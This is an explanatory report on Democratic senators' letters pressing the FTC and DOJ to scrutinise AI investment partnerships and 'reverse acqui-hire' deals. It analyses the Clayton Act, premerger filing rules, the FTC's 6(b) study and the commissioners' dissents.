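# Members of Congress pressing the FTC and DOJ for antitrust scrutiny of AI partnerships

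## The deals and the law behind the letters

Since 2024, a small group of US senators has pressed the federal antitrust agencies to investigate the deals that tie leading AI companies to Microsoft, Amazon and Google. Elizabeth Warren of Massachusetts and Ron Wyden of Oregon, both Democrats, have led the effort. They write to the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) and the Justice Department's Antitrust Division (DOJ), which share enforcement of US antitrust law, and sometimes to the companies.

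Many of the letters concern AI partnerships, in which a cloud provider (a company that rents out computing power) invests in an AI developer (a company that trains large AI models) in exchange for equity, revenue, access or control rights, without buying the developer outright. Other letters concern license-and-hire deals, in which a large firm licenses a start-up's technology and hires its leading staff without buying the company. The senators call this a "reverse acqui-hire".

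Senators write letters because they cannot bring cases, as the Clayton Act of 1914 gives members of Congress no part in enforcement. The FTC and DOJ can go to court to block or undo an acquisition. The act also allows lawsuits by state attorneys general on behalf of their residents, and by anyone whose business or property has been injured by an antitrust violation.

A letter lets its signers ask questions in public. It attracts press coverage, offers agency staff a legal theory, and creates a dated public record of the questions and any refusal to answer them. The Senate's say over agency budgets and appointments gives a letter some weight, but nobody has to reply. A congressional committee can issue a subpoena, which carries legal penalties for defiance, but an individual senator cannot. The majority party chairs the committees and in practice decides whether to issue subpoenas. Republicans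 have held the Senate majority since January 2025, so most of the signers have been in the minority for most of the period. Warren and Wyden are the senior Democrats on the Banking and Finance Committees, which gives them staff and a platform but not the power to issue subpoenas alone.

The section of the U.S. Code on merger filings bars the agencies from making those filings public, except where an administrative or court proceeding requires it. The section does not prevent disclosure to either chamber of Congress or to authorized committees, but it does not mention individual members, so a senator writing alone may not know whether the companies in a deal filed anything.

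### The three partnerships

The FTC staff report *Partnerships Between Cloud Service Providers and AI Developers* (January 2025) compiles the public figures for the three largest partnerships.

| Partnership | Publicly reported investment | Publicly reported promise to spend on the investor's cloud |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft–OpenAI | $13.75 billion | "Billions" |
| Amazon–Anthropic | $8 billion | At least $4 billion, not counting any promise tied to the second half of the investment |
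| Google–Anthropic | $2.55 billion | At least $3 billion |

The investments totaled $24.3 billion as of January 2025, counting both money paid and money pledged. Microsoft's figure combines $13 billion in funding commitments that it disclosed to investors with $750 million that the press reported in October 2024. Google's includes $550 million from earlier in 2023 and a pledge of "up to" $2 billion from October of that year. Amazon invested $4 billion twice, and with the second investment, in November 2024, Anthropic agreed to train and run its future models on Amazon's own chips.

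Microsoft, Amazon and Google invested in AI developers without acquiring them. According to press reports cited by FTC staff, Amazon and Google hold non-voting shares in Anthropic. Microsoft invested in OpenAI Global, LLC, and as of January 2025 the staff knew of no public description of exactly what Microsoft owned. The investors' other rights vary by deal and include a share of revenue, a right to be consulted, and exclusive or preferential access to models. Microsoft also had an observer seat on OpenAI's board until July 2024.

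All three cloud providers train their own AI models, so each is financing a company that is both its customer and its competitor. Much of the antitrust argument starts from that fact.

### How a cloud commitment works

The right-hand column of the table lists cloud commitments, which are a developer's promises to spend much of the investment on the investor's own cloud services. In a hypothetical deal, Cloudco invests $1 billion in Modelco in exchange for shares, and Modelco promises to spend $700 million on Cloudco's servers over three years. Modelco pays the $700 million back to Cloudco as it rents the servers to train its models, and Cloudco records the money as cloud revenue. Modelco has $300 million left for salaries and everything else.

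Suppose supplying those servers costs Cloudco $400 million. Cloudco has then spent $1.4 billion and taken in $700 million, so its nominal $1 billion stake has cost it $700 million net. It also still owns the hardware, which it can rent to somebody else if Modelco fails. The FTC staff call this pattern "circular spending" and describe it as one way a cloud provider may limit its possible losses. In Google's case, Anthropic's reported spending commitment was larger than Google's reported investment, so Anthropic would have to find part of the money elsewhere.

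The bargain may make sense for the developer. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said in April 2024 that the models then in training cost close to $1 billion, and he expected the figure to reach $5 billion or $10 billion in 2025 and 2026. A company with those costs has to buy computing power from someone, and an investor that supplies it at a discount helps meet its need for both money and computing power. The concern for competition is that rival cloud providers cannot bid for the promised spending, and that the developer may find it expensive to switch. At least one of the companies has said publicly that it negotiates investments and cloud contracts separately, though the FTC staff thought internal documents suggested that several of them link the two.

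### Section 7: acquisitions that may lessen competition

The main law used to challenge such deals is section 7 of the Clayton Act. It forbids a company to acquire "the whole or any part" of another company's stock or assets where the effect "may be substantially to lessen competition, or to tend to create a monopoly". Buying a minority stake or some of a firm's assets can therefore break the law. A plaintiff need not wait for prices to rise, because the test is based on probable effects.

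Section 7 does not expressly require that the stock carry votes. On that reading, it could cover Amazon's and Google's reported holdings in Anthropic, even though neither company can use its shares to elect a director. A contract solely for cloud services is harder to bring under section 7 because it does not obviously transfer stock or assets. The agencies would more naturally challenge an exclusive cloud contract under the Sherman Act, which covers anticompetitive agreements and monopolization, or, in the FTC's case, under section 5 of the FTC Act, which bans unfair methods of competition.

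Section 7 exempts a buyer who purchases stock "solely for investment" and does not use it, "by voting or otherwise", to lessen competition substantially. A cloud provider can argue that it is a passive investor because it has no votes. The counterargument is that passive investors do not usually obtain consultation rights, exclusivity and early access to the product. Neither argument settles a case by itself. The agency would still have to identify a market and show probable harm in it. It might show, for example, that a cloud provider with a stake in one developer would have reason to withhold scarce computing power from the others, or to compete less hard against the developer it part-owns.

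### Section 8: the same people on competing boards

Section 8 of the Clayton Act deals with interlocking directorates. Under the U.S. Code, no person shall "serve as a director or officer in any two corporations" that compete, subject to some exceptions. The FTC's *Revised Jurisdictional Thresholds for Section 8 of the Clayton Act* (2026) set the current limits. For the section to apply, each corporation must have capital, surplus and undivided profits of more than $54,402,000 and competing sales of at least $5,440,200. Large technology firms easily meet the capital test.

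Unlike section 7, this rule treats the overlap itself as the violation and requires no proof that competition has suffered. The Clayton Act also defines "person" to include corporations, which supports the view that a firm may not put different employees on the two boards. But the section covers only directors and officers. An observer, who attends board meetings without a vote, is neither, so it was doubtful that the section applied to Microsoft's former observer seat at OpenAI. OpenAI's unusual legal form raised another doubt, since section 8 applies to corporations. The overlap was clearer when Reid Hoffman sat on both companies' boards, which he did for more than three years before leaving OpenAI's in March 2023.

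### Premerger notification

Section 7 cases are easier to bring before a deal closes, so the Hart-Scott-Rodino Act of 1976 requires the parties to a large acquisition to notify the FTC and DOJ and then wait, ordinarily for 30 days. Within that time, either agency can demand more information and extend the wait until 30 days after it receives the material. A company that fails to make a required filing faces a civil penalty for each day of the violation.

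The thresholds rise with national output each year. Under the FTC's *Revised Jurisdictional Thresholds for Section 7A of the Clayton Act* (2026), in force since February 17, 2026, the duty to report a deal starts at $133.9 million. Between that sum and $535.5 million, the duty applies only if, roughly, one party has annual sales or assets of at least $267.8 million and the other has at least $26.8 million. Above $535.5 million, the size of the parties does not matter.

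All three partnerships far exceed these figures, so their form, not their size, explains the lack of a filing. Nylen (2024), in *FTC sends subpoenas to Microsoft, Alphabet, Amazon amid antitrust concerns*, gave the reasons for each deal. Microsoft did not report its OpenAI investment because the stake did not amount to control under US law and OpenAI was not an ordinary corporation. Amazon and Google had bought convertible notes, debt that later turns into shares, and these require no notice until they convert. Even conversion may not trigger a filing if the new shares carry no vote, because the notification statute, unlike section 7, covers "voting securities" and assets. It also exempts passive holdings of up to 10 percent of a company's voting securities.

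Large technology firms had used such gaps before. In 2021 the FTC published a study of acquisitions by Alphabet, Amazon, Apple, Facebook and Microsoft from 2010 to 2019. The five companies had completed 616 transactions that they did not have to report, and 94 of those were above the size threshold.

License-and-hire deals raise a different question, which is whether anyone has acquired anything. Hiring people is not buying an asset in the usual sense, so the answer tends to depend on the license. In an exchange with a lawyer about a drug license, FTC staff agreed that their office treats an exclusive license as the transfer of an asset, which may need a filing, only if it shuts out even the company that grants it (FTC 2009). Exclusivity within one territory or for one use can be enough. A non-exclusive license transfers no asset, because the grantor can go on using the technology. This informal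 staff guidance does not bind the Commission.

Companies have structured deals around that distinction. According to Cornerstone Research's *Acquihires and Labor Markets*, the buyer usually hires key people, takes a non-exclusive license and leaves the start-up in existence, so the deal generally requires no filing. Torys' *US antitrust regulators concerned with "acqui-hiring" in the tech sector* (2026) describes how a method for salvaging failed start-ups became a structure for multibillion-dollar transactions.

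Microsoft's 2024 deal with the start-up Inflection followed the pattern and closed without a premerger notice. Fridman (2026), in a law review comment, thinks existing law already covers it. Inflection's staff left en masse, its new leaders changed direction, and Microsoft took over the old mission. Fridman considers the effect on competition nearly the same as that of a takeover, and argues that the agencies should treat such a deal as an acquisition of assets and require a filing. The argument describes what happened to Inflection well, but a start-up does not own its workers and cannot sell them, because they are free to resign. Much of the case for requiring a filing therefore depends on the license, or on the FTC's rule against structuring deals to avoid notification.

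Section 7's ban on anticompetitive acquisitions applies even to deals that companies don't have to report. Under the U.S. Code, an agency's failure to act during the waiting period does not bar a later case "at any time". The agencies can also challenge deals below the filing thresholds, as Lex Mundi's *Global Merger Notification Guide* notes, and deals that they reviewed earlier and let through. Without a filing, however, they have less time and information. They may learn of a deal from the newspapers, after staff have moved and the companies have shared their technology. By then, a court will find it much harder to restore the earlier state of competition.

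### Section 6(b): answers without an accusation

Section 6(b) of the FTC Act lets the FTC get information about deals that nobody reported, by ordering a company to answer written questions about its business, conduct, management and relations with other companies. Unlike a senator's letter, the order requires a response. The FTC can issue one without suspecting a violation or having a particular case in mind.

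In January 2024 the Commission used it to question the five companies in the three partnerships. The Commission asked for the agreements, the reasoning behind them, the companies' analyses of competition, and whatever they had told other governments. It also asked how the agreements affected matters such as product releases and oversight in practice, and about competition for AI inputs such as computing power. The companies sent their answers through September 2024.

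Section 6(b) lets the FTC collect information, but the agency cannot use a study to block a deal or fine a company. It must aggregate or anonymize trade secrets and confidential commercial information before publishing. Nylen reported that the FTC can use the answers to open an investigation or assist an existing one. DOJ has no equivalent power to run a general market study, and relies on formal demands for documents and testimony when it investigates a possible violation. FTC studies can be slow. When the agency sent its AI orders, it was still finishing studies of pharmaceutical middlemen and supply chains that it had begun in 2021 and 2022.

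## The first appeals to the FTC and DOJ, 2023 to 2024

No member of either chamber is known to have written to the FTC or DOJ about these deals in 2023. Senator Ted Cruz, a Texas Republican, wrote to Lina Khan, then the FTC's chair, about AI that September. But he was complaining that the agency planned to police AI without authority from Congress, according to the Senate Commerce Committee's *Sen. Cruz Seeks Answers on FTC's Lawless Attempt at Regulating AI*. Warren was writing to regulators about health care and banking. Her office later attached a list of her antitrust work since May 2023 to a press release, *Warren, Wyden Launch Investigation into Google, Microsoft Partnerships with AI Developers* (2025), and the list includes no 2023 letter on AI deals. This is weak evidence that she sent none, because the list also omits a July 2024 letter on the subject that she signed.

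Advocacy groups raised concerns about AI partnerships before members of Congress did. On December 4, 2023, the Tech Oversight Project (2023) and ten other groups wrote to Lael Brainard, director of the White House's National Economic Council. They objected to the minority stakes that Microsoft, Google and Amazon had bought in OpenAI and Anthropic, and asked the administration to do more against anticompetitive conduct in AI.

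On December 20, Demand Progress, a progressive advocacy group, and 22 others took the complaint to Khan and to Jonathan Kanter, who ran DOJ's Antitrust Division. OpenAI had just fired and rehired its chief executive and given Microsoft a non-voting observer's seat on its board. Section 8 of the Clayton Act covers directors and officers, not observers, so the groups turned to section 5 of the FTC Act. The FTC had said in a 2022 policy statement that section 5 could reach interlocks that the Clayton Act's wording doesn't cover, but its example concerned directors and officers, so extending it to observers was an inference. The FTC also ordinarily has no jurisdiction over nonprofits, but the groups argued that it could reach OpenAI's nonprofit parent because the parent ran a for-profit business and worked for the benefit of investors such as Microsoft.

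Nobody tested that theory in court. Microsoft gave up the seat in July 2024 to ease regulators' concerns, but an FTC source said the change was unlikely to resolve them (The Japan Times, 2024).

The FTC had already begun a preliminary inquiry into Microsoft's stake in OpenAI earlier in the month that the Demand Progress letter arrived, according to the Washington Examiner's *Microsoft investment in OpenAI under scrutiny from FTC and UK watchdog*. It opened its 6(b) study of the three partnerships in January 2024. The senators sent their first letter six months later, prompted by a different kind of deal.

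### Microsoft and Inflection

Mustafa Suleyman, a co-founder of the AI lab DeepMind, and Karén Simonyan, a leading researcher there, started Inflection in 2022 to build a friendly personal chatbot called Pi. The company raised more than $1.5 billion from Microsoft, Nvidia, Bill Gates and others, and investors valued it at about $4 billion. In March 2024 Suleyman left to run Microsoft's new AI division, Microsoft AI. Simonyan and nearly all of Inflection's roughly 70 employees went with him.

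Microsoft paid Inflection $650 million. According to *Reverse Acquihires in AI* (Haekens, 2026), $620 million was for a license to Inflection's technology and $30 million was for a promise not to sue Microsoft for poaching its employees. Only two employees stayed at Inflection. New managers took over and switched to selling the technology to businesses.

On June 6 the *Wall Street Journal* reported that the FTC was investigating Microsoft's deal with Inflection. According to the summary of that report in Redmond Channel Partner's *Microsoft's Not-Acquisition of Inflection Draws Antitrust Concerns* (2024), the agency had subpoenaed both companies for documents going back two years and wanted to know whether Microsoft had designed the deal to gain control of Inflection while avoiding review. Ted Shelton, an Inflection executive, replied that Microsoft had "no investment in our company", although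 Microsoft had been one of its backers. A Microsoft spokesperson told Neowin that the company was confident it had met its reporting obligations (*The FTC has reportedly started an antitrust probe of Microsoft's deal*).

The payment was more than five times that year's filing threshold of $119.5 million. But the threshold applies to the value of the voting shares or assets a buyer acquires, not to the total payment. Microsoft did not buy Inflection's stock. The law firm HSF Kramer's *When Is a Transaction That Avoids HSR a Transaction for Avoidance* (2026) explains that under the FTC's long-standing practice, neither hiring people nor taking a non-exclusive license requires a filing, whatever the price. If Inflection's license was non-exclusive, as is usual in these deals, the $620 million does not count toward the threshold. The remaining $30 million is below the threshold, even if a promise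 not to sue is an asset.

The FTC's best answer was probably its avoidance rule, Rule 801.90, under which the agencies disregard any device a company uses to avoid a filing and apply the act to the substance of the deal. FTC staff have reduced the inquiry to whether the benefit that led the parties to choose the structure comes from avoiding or delaying a filing. That focus on motive would explain the subpoenas for two years of documents. Microsoft may have had other motives. Fortune (2024), for instance, read the deal as an attempt to avoid relying too heavily on OpenAI.

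The agencies have seldom used the rule, and their past cases look different from license-and-hire deals. In the 1980s some investors kept their own holdings below the threshold by having banks agree to buy shares and hand them over later. Donald Trump paid $750,000 to settle one such case in 1988. In 2016 Canon paid $6.1 billion for options and a single non-voting share in a Toshiba subsidiary, and took control only after it had filed and obtained clearance. Canon and Toshiba later paid $2.5 million each. HSF Kramer argues that license-and-hire deals have none of the features that exposed these schemes, such as a hidden agent or a structure that changes after clearance. The buyers in those cases were always going to end up with voting shares that they would have had to report, whereas Microsoft never took control of Inflection's voting shares.

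Even proof of a bad motive might not be enough, because once the agencies disregard the deal's form, they still have to find something reportable in its substance. Fridman proposes Inflection's know-how and business information, citing how the agencies treat such intangible assets when they order merging companies to sell part of a business. Regulators would look at how much money and how many people moved, and at whether the large firm took over the start-up's old work. Inflection would be a strong candidate on all of these. HSF Kramer's reading is closer to the FTC's existing practice, though, which companies had relied on for years. The firm allows for an exception where a start-up dissolves after granting the license, since a license that is non-exclusive on paper may then be exclusive in fact, but Inflection did not dissolve and still had two employees and a new business plan.

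### The letter of July 11, 2024

Three months later, Amazon made a similar deal with Adept, a start-up founded in 2022 that built AI systems to carry out written instructions on a computer. On June 28, 2024, Adept announced that its chief executive, David Luan, and others were leaving for Amazon, which would also license Adept's models and some of its data.

Wyden, Warren and Peter Welch, a Vermont Democrat, wrote to Khan and Kanter on July 11. They asked both agencies to bring enforcement action against any technology company found to be behaving anticompetitively, "including through the growing practice of 'reverse acqui-hiring'" (Office of Senator Ron Wyden, 2024). They also asked Khan to investigate Amazon's deal with Adept on the same basis as Microsoft's with Inflection. The letter cites no statute and sets no deadline for a reply.

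The senators wrote that "close to 66%" of Adept's employees, including several co-founders, had reportedly gone to Amazon. They saw a conflict of interest because Amazon had invested $4 billion in Anthropic, which had been competing with Adept to build large, general-purpose models. They compared Amazon with Microsoft, which they said had "effectively eliminated a major competitor to OpenAI" while holding a $13 billion investment in OpenAI.

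The senators described the industry as a stack of three layers, each dependent on the one below, to show that these deals were part of a wider pattern.

| Layer | Companies named | Evidence of concentration given |
|---|---|---|
| Applications, including the models behind them | OpenAI, Anthropic, Inflection | The three best-funded start-ups at the end of 2023, all backed by Microsoft, Amazon or Google |
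| Cloud infrastructure | Amazon, Microsoft, Google | 70% of the market between them |
| Hardware | TSMC, which manufactures chips, and Nvidia, which designs them | Nvidia has 90% of the market for GPUs, the chips used to train large models |

The letter's figures are weakest for the top layer, which matters most to the request because Adept and Inflection both belonged to it. The senators gave no market shares for that layer, only amounts invested. They wrote that Microsoft had put $1.5 billion into Inflection, which looks wrong because Fridman gives roughly that sum as the total from all of Inflection's investors. They also noted that Microsoft, Amazon, Google, Apple and Meta were reportedly developing their own models, which gives the large firms more reach but also means more competitors in that layer. An agency challenging the Adept deal would have had to define a market and show probable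 harm in it, and the letter contains little that would help with either.

The senators then claimed that consolidation harms consumers, innovation and national security. They argued that consumers lack alternatives when thousands of applications run on a few models, so racial or economic bias in one model could affect large parts of the public. They also argued that dominant firms gain control of or eliminate potential competitors by buying them, investing in them or hiring their staff, and that start-ups often depend on cloud services owned by larger rivals. Finally, they feared that attacks on models built or controlled by large firms could expose private data, poison public information and disrupt the economy.

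Only the innovation argument fits easily within section 7 of the Clayton Act, which prohibits acquisitions that may substantially lessen competition. Less choice for consumers can count as harm to competition, but a model could produce biased output even in a market with many competitors. The security argument requires showing that a few large developers are easier to attack than many small ones, or that successful attacks on them do more damage, and the senators did not show either.

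Some evidence counts against the innovation argument in Adept's case. The start-up had raised more than $400 million and was once worth over $1 billion, but it had not launched a successful commercial product, according to Reuters' *FTC seeking details on Amazon deal with AI startup Adept, source says* (2024). Adept said that building its own models would have required more capital, and that the deal would let it concentrate on AI agents. If Adept was about to stop trying to build general-purpose models anyway, Amazon removed less competition than the senators supposed.

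The senators also made a legal claim that was too broad. They contrasted Amazon's deal with an ordinary acqui-hire, in which a large firm buys a start-up mainly to get its employees, and called the latter "a formal acquisition that undergoes regulatory scrutiny". That is true only of purchases large enough to report. In 2024 a company could buy a start-up for $100 million, keep the engineers and close the rest without filing anything. The comparison works better for Adept, since a purchase at anything near its old valuation would have been far above the reporting threshold. But outsiders could not tell how the price of the actual deal compared with the threshold, because it was unclear how much Amazon had paid for the license or whether it had compensated Adept's investors.

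The senators' last request, which had little to do with Amazon, was for the agencies to protect open-source AI. Open-source models have publicly available weights, training data and code, so developers can build on them without depending on a large firm, and researchers can inspect them for flaws. The senators worried that new enforcement might burden open-source developers disproportionately and so strengthen the dominant companies. They did not say which measures they had in mind.

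### The Adept and Inflection inquiries

On July 16, five days after the date of the letter, Reuters reported that the FTC had asked Amazon for more details about the Adept deal. The agency's questions were informal, and Reuters noted that such inquiries do not always lead to an official investigation. The FTC had reportedly gone further with Inflection by issuing subpoenas, so it was unclear whether the senators had got an inquiry "on the same basis".

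The timing is weak evidence that the letter prompted the FTC's inquiry. Reuters relied on an unnamed source, gave no date for the start of the inquiry and did not mention the letter. CNBC's account, carried by NBC Philadelphia, mentioned Wyden's criticism of the deal but did not link it to the FTC's questions. Welch's office did not announce the letter until July 17, in *Welch, Wyden, Warren Urge Biden Administration to Crack Down on Big Tech* (2024). Khan could have read it on July 11 and acted within days. But her staff were already investigating a nearly identical deal, so they had an obvious reason to ask about this one unprompted.

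Neither inquiry has a known outcome. HSF Kramer's May 2026 account of past avoidance cases includes no license-and-hire deal, so probably neither inquiry had led to a charge under that rule by then. The FTC may have closed one or both without announcing it.

Regulators abroad did reach decisions on Inflection. Britain's Competition and Markets Authority opened a merger inquiry on July 16, 2024, and cleared the deal on September 4, according to its *Microsoft / Inflection inquiry* (2024). Newsday reported that the authority found that hiring the team amounted to a "merger situation" but saw no realistic prospect of a substantial loss of competition. Germany's Federal Cartel Office concluded in November that the deal was a "concentration" under German merger law, but declined jurisdiction because Inflection had too little business in the country, according to Cleary Gottlieb's *FCO Finds That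 Microsoft's Hiring of Key Inflection Employees* (2024). Both decisions support the senators' view that such a deal can amount to a merger, but the British one counts against their view that this deal was harmful, at least in Britain.

### Two letters in September 2024

Warren wrote alone to Kanter on September 5 about Nvidia's conduct as a chip supplier. Two days earlier, Bloomberg had reported that DOJ had sent subpoenas to Nvidia and other companies (King and Nylen, 2024, *Nvidia slapped with subpoena as legal challenges mount*). In the letter, which her office published, Warren welcomed the investigation, accused Nvidia of locking in customers by bundling its chips with software and services, and put its share of the data center GPU market at 98%. In December, Representative Mary Gay Scanlon, a Pennsylvania Democrat, also urged Kanter to continue the investigation, according to Sludge's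 *Groups Urge State AGs to Bring Antitrust Cases Against Nvidia* (2024).

On September 10, Amy Klobuchar of Minnesota and seven other Democrats, including Warren, wrote to both agencies about AI summaries of news and other online content. They argued that a search engine that answers a question with an AI summary keeps readers away from the sites that supplied the material. A publisher could keep its work out of the summaries only by leaving the search results. They asked whether such features are exclusionary conduct or an unfair method of competition, but did not mention investments in AI developers or the hiring of their staff. Senator Dick Durbin's office published the full text in *Durbin, Duckworth Join Klobuchar, Colleagues To Urge DOJ, FTC To Investigate* (2024).

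## The FTC's study and the senators' questions to the companies, 2025

The FTC published the results of its 6(b) study on January 17, 2025, almost a year after ordering the five companies to answer its questions and three days before Donald Trump returned to office. FTC staff had chosen the three partnerships because press reports suggested they were the largest of their kind. The staff used public reporting and the contracts, internal documents and written answers that the companies sent through September 2024. They did not collect evidence from rival developers or other cloud providers. They did not conclude whether anyone had broken the law, and cautioned that they had not done a formal legal or economic analysis.

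Confidentiality rules also limited what the FTC's staff could publish. The staff blacked out many passages and often wrote that "at least one" partnership had a given term without naming the companies, so readers cannot always tell whom a restriction binds.

### What the contracts contain

An investor in one of these partnerships gains if its developer does well. According to press reports, Microsoft's share of OpenAI's profits is capped at $92 billion, and all three deals give the cloud provider part of the revenue from the developer's models. That reportedly includes sales through the developer's own API, which lets other companies connect their software to a model. Internal documents showed that some of the companies saw a full takeover of the developer as possible, while others were less receptive to the idea.

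At least one contract also lets the investing cloud provider's executives advise the developer, and at least one entitles the provider to advance notice of important decisions. The companies used these rights to varying degrees. When Microsoft gave up its observer seat at OpenAI, a spokesperson said Microsoft would still receive information from the company.

One of the tighter restrictions barred at least one developer from releasing a new model on its own before putting it on its investor's cloud, and from keeping substantially better models for its direct customers. OpenAI had also agreed to use Microsoft as its exclusive cloud provider, as the two companies announced in 2019 and confirmed in 2023.

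The documents help explain why cloud providers wanted spending commitments. One provider listed the prospect of a large commitment first among its strategic reasons for the partnership. One noted that if its partner ran out of money, it could resell the server capacity or use it internally. In September 2023, Anthropic made a spending commitment to Amazon, reportedly $4 billion over five years.

In return, developers got discounted and sometimes exclusive computing power. The staff found that some partners' discounts were well above certain advertised ones, which varied widely. Google publicly offered about 56% off some AI servers to customers who committed for three years, while an industry guide called a 6% discount reasonable for a customer spending $1 million a year with Amazon. The staff did not study the discounts that other large customers negotiate privately, so they could not say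 whether the partners had received special treatment. Microsoft also built a supercomputer exclusively for OpenAI, and in 2020 described it as one of the five most powerful publicly disclosed in the world.

The companies exchanged people and data too. Under at least one partnership, employees could spend most of their time working inside the other company. One company called these employees "the primary vehicle" for passing on technology. At least one cloud provider had access to the output of its partner's models and planned to train its own models on it. One saw weekly figures on its partner's revenue. At least one developer wanted training data from its investor's products. Developers also helped design their investors' chips, and one provider thought its partnership would give it a "multi-year crystal ball" into what AI companies would need.

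### What the staff thought could go wrong

In the fifth section of their report, the staff listed three "areas to watch": access to computing power and talent, the cost of switching cloud providers, and sensitive information.

The investors supply servers that every large developer needs, including developers in which they have no stake. A cloud provider might hold back servers from its partner's competitors. Restrictions on the partner could also hurt rival cloud providers, which would lose a large customer and a chance to grow. The staff had good evidence that servers were scarce. In 2023 one provider wrote that it was "unable to serve a growing number of startups", and some developers reported waiting months. But the staff did not show that any provider had withheld servers to protect its investment, and a provider short of chips would have to turn customers away even if it had no stake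 in any developer.

The staff asked whether the partnerships might concentrate scarce researchers in a few firms, but did not reach a conclusion. The executives they cited as examples had left Inflection, Adept and the chatbot start-up Character.AI through license-and-hire deals rather than the three partnerships.

The evidence on switching cloud providers is more direct. A developer that has promised billions to one provider has less to spend with another. If it writes its software for Amazon's chips, it has to rewrite parts of that software to leave, because Amazon offers those chips only on its own cloud. In July 2019, OpenAI agreed to move to Microsoft's cloud. Changes to its public code suggest it was still moving 17 months later.

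The staff also worried that sensitive information about a partner's methods, customers and revenue could help a cloud provider compete with it. One provider noted that its partner "continues to feel competitive threat from" it, and another document mentioned the risk of cloud providers "cloning" their partners' research. The providers also run marketplaces where customers choose among many developers' models (Microsoft's listed nearly 1,700 in 2024), and can see which models customers use. They would keep that advantage even without the partnerships, because it comes from running the marketplaces.

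### The vote and the dissents

The commissioners voted 5-0 to publish the report, but the two Republicans, Andrew Ferguson and Melissa Holyoak, dissented from the section on areas to watch. Ferguson (2025), in *Concurring and Dissenting Statement of Commissioner Andrew N. Ferguson*, argued that such a quick and narrow study could not support broad conclusions about the industry, or even about the three deals. The staff had said that analyzing the effect on competition was beyond the report's scope. Ferguson advised readers to skip the section or read it with "tremendous skepticism".

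Ferguson thought the partnerships could be harmful. He wrote that AI might be the most significant challenge to Big Tech since those firms became dominant, and wanted the FTC to ensure that they "do not control AI innovators in order to blunt any potential competitive threats". He also feared that hasty regulation would stifle the technology or drive it abroad. His complaint about the evidence is fair, since the staff had heard from nobody outside the deals. But the staff had presented risks rather than findings, as Ferguson did in his own warning.

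Holyoak (2025), in *Concurring and Dissenting Statement of Commissioner Melissa Holyoak*, shared these concerns but thought the study left "no doubt" that Google, Amazon and Microsoft play significant roles in shaping AI markets. She suggested the FTC might later examine whether agreements between such companies include terms that restrict free speech. Ferguson, who was skeptical of the staff's warnings, would oversee any follow-up because Trump made him the FTC's chair on January 20.

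### The letters of April 7, 2025

Less than three months later, Warren and Wyden wrote to the chief executives of Google and Anthropic, Sundar Pichai and Dario Amodei, and separately to those of Microsoft and OpenAI, Satya Nadella and Sam Altman. According to The Hill's *Democrats demand information from Microsoft, Google on AI deals*, the senators asked how much the developers had paid for computing power, whether the deals gave Google or Microsoft exclusive rights to license the models, and whether the companies shared staff. Godoy reported for Reuters that they also asked whether Google or Microsoft planned to buy its partner. The FTC had already compelled answers on much of this but could not publish them company by company.

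The senators set a deadline of April 21. Microsoft declined to comment to The Hill, and the other three companies did not immediately respond to its questions. It is unclear whether any of the four answered the senators.

The senators sent no letter to Amazon and did not explain the omission. Amazon's $8 billion investment in Anthropic was more than three times Google's in the FTC's table, and Amazon's chips were one of the staff's main examples of a technical barrier to switching.

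The senators' main quotation from the FTC was misleading. Senator Elizabeth Warren's office said the agency had warned that these partnerships might pose risks such as "locking in the market dominance of large incumbent technology firms". Lina Khan wrote those words about the spread of AI in general, in a *New York Times* op-ed in May 2023, eight months before the study began. FTC staff quoted her in their conclusion, on page 37, as an example of risks that the Commission's leaders had recognized. Warren's office replaced the subject of the phrase, "the expanding adoption of A.I.", with an ellipsis. The staff's own work would have supported a narrower claim, such as that some contracts could make it harder for a developer to change cloud providers.

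Warren's office also did not clearly distinguish between two kinds of deal. It described cloud providers that hire away a developer's best people and take an exclusive license to its technology, "effectively swallowing the start-up". Microsoft had done something similar with Inflection, but Google had not done this with Anthropic, nor had Microsoft with OpenAI.

### Was there a "blatant violation"?

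In the most serious accusation, Warren's office said that individuals had held board positions at both a cloud provider and a developer, "in a blatant violation of U.S. antitrust law". Of the two partnerships in the letters, this fits only Microsoft's with OpenAI. Google owned 14% of Anthropic but had no voting rights, board seat or board observer there, according to a *New York Times* report that The Hill cited.

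Elon Musk, a co-founder of OpenAI, was suing OpenAI and Microsoft, in part over their shared board members. On January 10, the Department of Justice and the FTC filed the *Statement of Interest of the United States and Federal Trade Commission* (2025) in that case. They argued that a board member's resignation does not by itself end a case, because the company may break the law again or keep using sensitive information. They took no position on the facts that Musk alleged.

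Reid Hoffman is the clearer example, because he was a full director of both companies. FTC staff put the overlap at more than three years, and Musk's complaint at six. But section 8 of the Clayton Act does not apply if either company's competing sales are below 2% of its total sales. For Microsoft, 2% is several billion dollars a year. Before Hoffman left OpenAI's board in March 2023, when ChatGPT was about three months old, Microsoft probably earned far less than that from products that competed with OpenAI's. The law also gives directors a year's grace if a change in circumstances creates the conflict after their election. An agency could try to define the competing products more broadly, but a violation that depends on such an argument is not blatant.

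Deannah Templeton, a Microsoft executive, held the observer seat from November 2023 to July 2024. The agencies argued that a company cannot escape section 8 by giving its agent on a competitor's board another title. They said observers are not exempt, according to The Star's *US supports Musk argument in OpenAI lawsuit* (2025). The law firm Cadwalader noted that the FTC was unanimous on this and thought it unlikely to change its position under Republican control. In *Concurring Statement of Commissioner Andrew N. Ferguson* (2025), Ferguson supported the filing but would have left out an argument based on the FTC Act, and Holyoak joined him. The agencies' position gives the senators better support on the observer seat than the wording of the statute does.

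The judge in Musk's case, Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers, did not decide whether either overlap was illegal. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Denying Motion for a Preliminary Injunction* (2025), issued a month before the senators wrote, dismissed the claim because Hoffman and Templeton had both left before Musk raised it, so he could not show a present or threatened injury. In the Supreme Court case Musk relied on, the director had resigned only after the government sued. In May 2026 Gonzalez Rogers dismissed the claims that had gone to trial, after a jury found that Musk had sued too late, according to OPB's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026). When Warren's office announced a violation, no court had found one and neither agency had alleged one.

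### Do the partnerships help or harm competition?

The senators argued that the partnerships could speed up consolidation, raise prices and stifle innovation. Defenders reply that the investments funded competition. OpenAI and Anthropic used the computing power their investors supplied to build products that compete with those of the largest technology firms. Nadella made a similar argument in January 2024, saying that Microsoft builds the computing power, OpenAI trains models on it, and each company reinforces the other (Fortune, 2024).

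The companies' internal documents give mixed evidence on whether the partnerships reduce competition. Executives at one cloud provider agreed that it made no sense to "double-spend" on generative AI when they had already invested in a developer, which suggests the investment replaced a competing model. But at least one provider described its partnership as a "bridge" until its own models were good enough, which suggests the investment would eventually produce another competitor.

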